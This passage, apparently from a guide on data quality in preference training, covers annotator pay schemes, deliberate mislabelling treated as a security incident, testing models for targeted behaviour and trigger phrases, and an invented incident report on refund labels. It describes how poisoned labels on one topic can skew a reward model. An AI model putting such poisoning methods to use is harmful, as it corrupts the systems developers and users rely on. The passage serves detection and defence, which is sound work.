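A developer can also try to prevent careless labels by changing how it checks and pays people. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, models an annotator who pays attention to a share *a* of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. When the company repeats a pair, the probability that the two answers match is

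(1 + *a*(1 − *v*)) / 2

where *v* allows for attentive people who change their minds. If *v* is 0.02, a fully attentive annotator matches 99% of the time and one who attends to 80% of pairs matches 89% of the time.

The company can then pay a bonus to everyone who reaches a threshold, or pay in proportion to the number of matches. Suppose it repeats 50 pairs and has set aside $20 per annotator. It could pay the full $20 for at least 45 matches, or 40 cents for each match. Someone with 44 matches would get nothing under the first scheme and $17.60 under the second.

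Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that proportional pay works better than a bonus when there are many checks. Both schemes fall short of an ideal in which the company can observe attention directly. Quadrupling the repeated pairs cuts that shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus. One reason is that a little bad luck near the threshold can cost an annotator the whole bonus, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that. In their related work on gold questions, Liu, Cai and colleagues add that annotators can respond to more accurate checks by easing off until they are just above the threshold.

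These results come from mathematics and simulations, and nobody has yet shown that real annotators respond this way. There is similar evidence on people who accept an AI tool's answer without checking it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes hidden audits with bonuses. In its simulations, annotators made some effort even when they responded to bonuses only 25–75% as strongly as the company had assumed.

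Neither payment scheme is much use against sabotage. Liu, Wang and colleagues say they do not assume bad intentions, and a consistent saboteur would collect full pay under their scheme. Gold questions would cost that person money, but might miss someone who mislabels a single topic. A bribe could also be worth more than the bonus.

Besides pay, some annotators care what the model learns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such annotators can gain influence by misreporting their preferences, depending on how the developer combines the labels. Researchers have designed methods that make honest answers the best strategy, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes a trade-off with the quality of the final model.

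### Treating sabotage as a security incident

If the evidence points to deliberate mislabelling, the developer should correct the known errors, suspend the labeller's account and review all work done through it, including other projects, any prompts the person wrote and any colleagues' work they approved. It should do the same for linked accounts, even though some of their owners may turn out to be innocent. The security team should also look for anyone who might have paid for or directed the mislabelling, and a lawyer should check whether the incident creates any legal duties.

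The developer should test the model for targeted behaviour, because a general test of 2,000 prompts will include only about two on a topic that makes up one prompt in a thousand. They should find the topics on which the person's labels were unusual and write a few hundred new prompts for each. Comparing the models trained with and without those labels, topic by topic, may reveal other topics to test. If the person wrote prompts too, the developer should also test for words or phrases that change the model's behaviour.

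A saboteur's remaining labels are rarely worth saving. If someone got 15 of 50 gold questions right, reversing all their labels would make about 70% of them correct, which is still worse than a careful rater's work.

### The cost of getting the verdict wrong

Mistaking carelessness for poisoning can cost a worker their income. The median worker in the Communications Workers of America survey earned about $435 for a 29-hour week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Suppose 1,000 raters each have a 4% chance of being saboteurs, as in the least suspicious version of the gold question example. Dismissing them all would remove about 40 saboteurs and 960 other people.

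Mistaking errors for sabotage can also hide bad working conditions. If the cause is an impossible time limit, the next worker will face the same limit and probably make the same errors, and the company will then blame that worker for sabotage too.

Removing annotators can distort the data as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Excluding people is therefore not a neutral form of cleaning, although the finding doesn't show which verdicts were right.

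A developer that dismisses sabotage as noise leaves most of it in place. If a saboteur entered 3,000 labels and the developer relabels a random 400 of them, it will find about 13% of the wrong ones. If it corrects only those, it will train on the other 87% while the saboteur keeps working.

A developer can limit both risks by continuing to pay the annotator during the investigation but keeping their new labels out of training. Two weeks' pay at the survey's median is $870, probably far less than the cost of retraining a large model. The annotator should also see the disputed tasks and have a chance to explain their labels before anyone makes a final decision.

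### A model finding

An incident report is more useful if it describes separately what the annotator did, why they did it, and how much damage it caused. The evidence for one may be much stronger than for another, and readers can't tell this from a word such as "malicious".

In this invented case, a travel company is training a chatbot and lets raters choose tasks by topic. Rater 112 labelled 3,000 of the 60,000 preference pairs, including 240 of the 400 about refunds.

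| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conduct | Rater 112 chose the worse response in 192 of 240 refund pairs (80%). Other raters did so in 10% of theirs. In a random sample of 300 of the rater's other pairs, 24 labels were wrong (8%), which is about average. |
| Evidence of intent | In comments on 30 of the wrong labels, the rater noted that the chosen response misstated the refund policy. Reading times were normal, and the rater used the scale correctly on other topics. In an interview, the rater said that a supervisor had asked for answers that discourage refunds. A message from the supervisor could mean this, but is ambiguous. Investigators found no linked accounts or outside payments. |
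| Effect | A reward model trained with the rater's labels preferred the better response in 48% of new refund pairs. Without those labels, the figure was 85%. Overall accuracy was 76% in both cases. No released chatbot has used the labels. |
| Confidence | Conduct: high. Effect on the reward model: high. Rater knew the responses were inaccurate: high. Rater meant to change the model against the company's wishes: low. |
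| Verdict | The rater knowingly chose inaccurate responses. The evidence does not establish data poisoning. |
| Next steps | Relabel all 240 refund pairs. Question the supervisor. Check the rater's other projects. Keep new labels out of training and continue to pay the rater until the investigation ends. |

If the supervisor confirms the request, the rater was trying to follow instructions, and the company needs to correct those instructions. If the message was about something else, poisoning becomes more likely, and the company should extend its security review. The entries for conduct and effect stay the same in either case.
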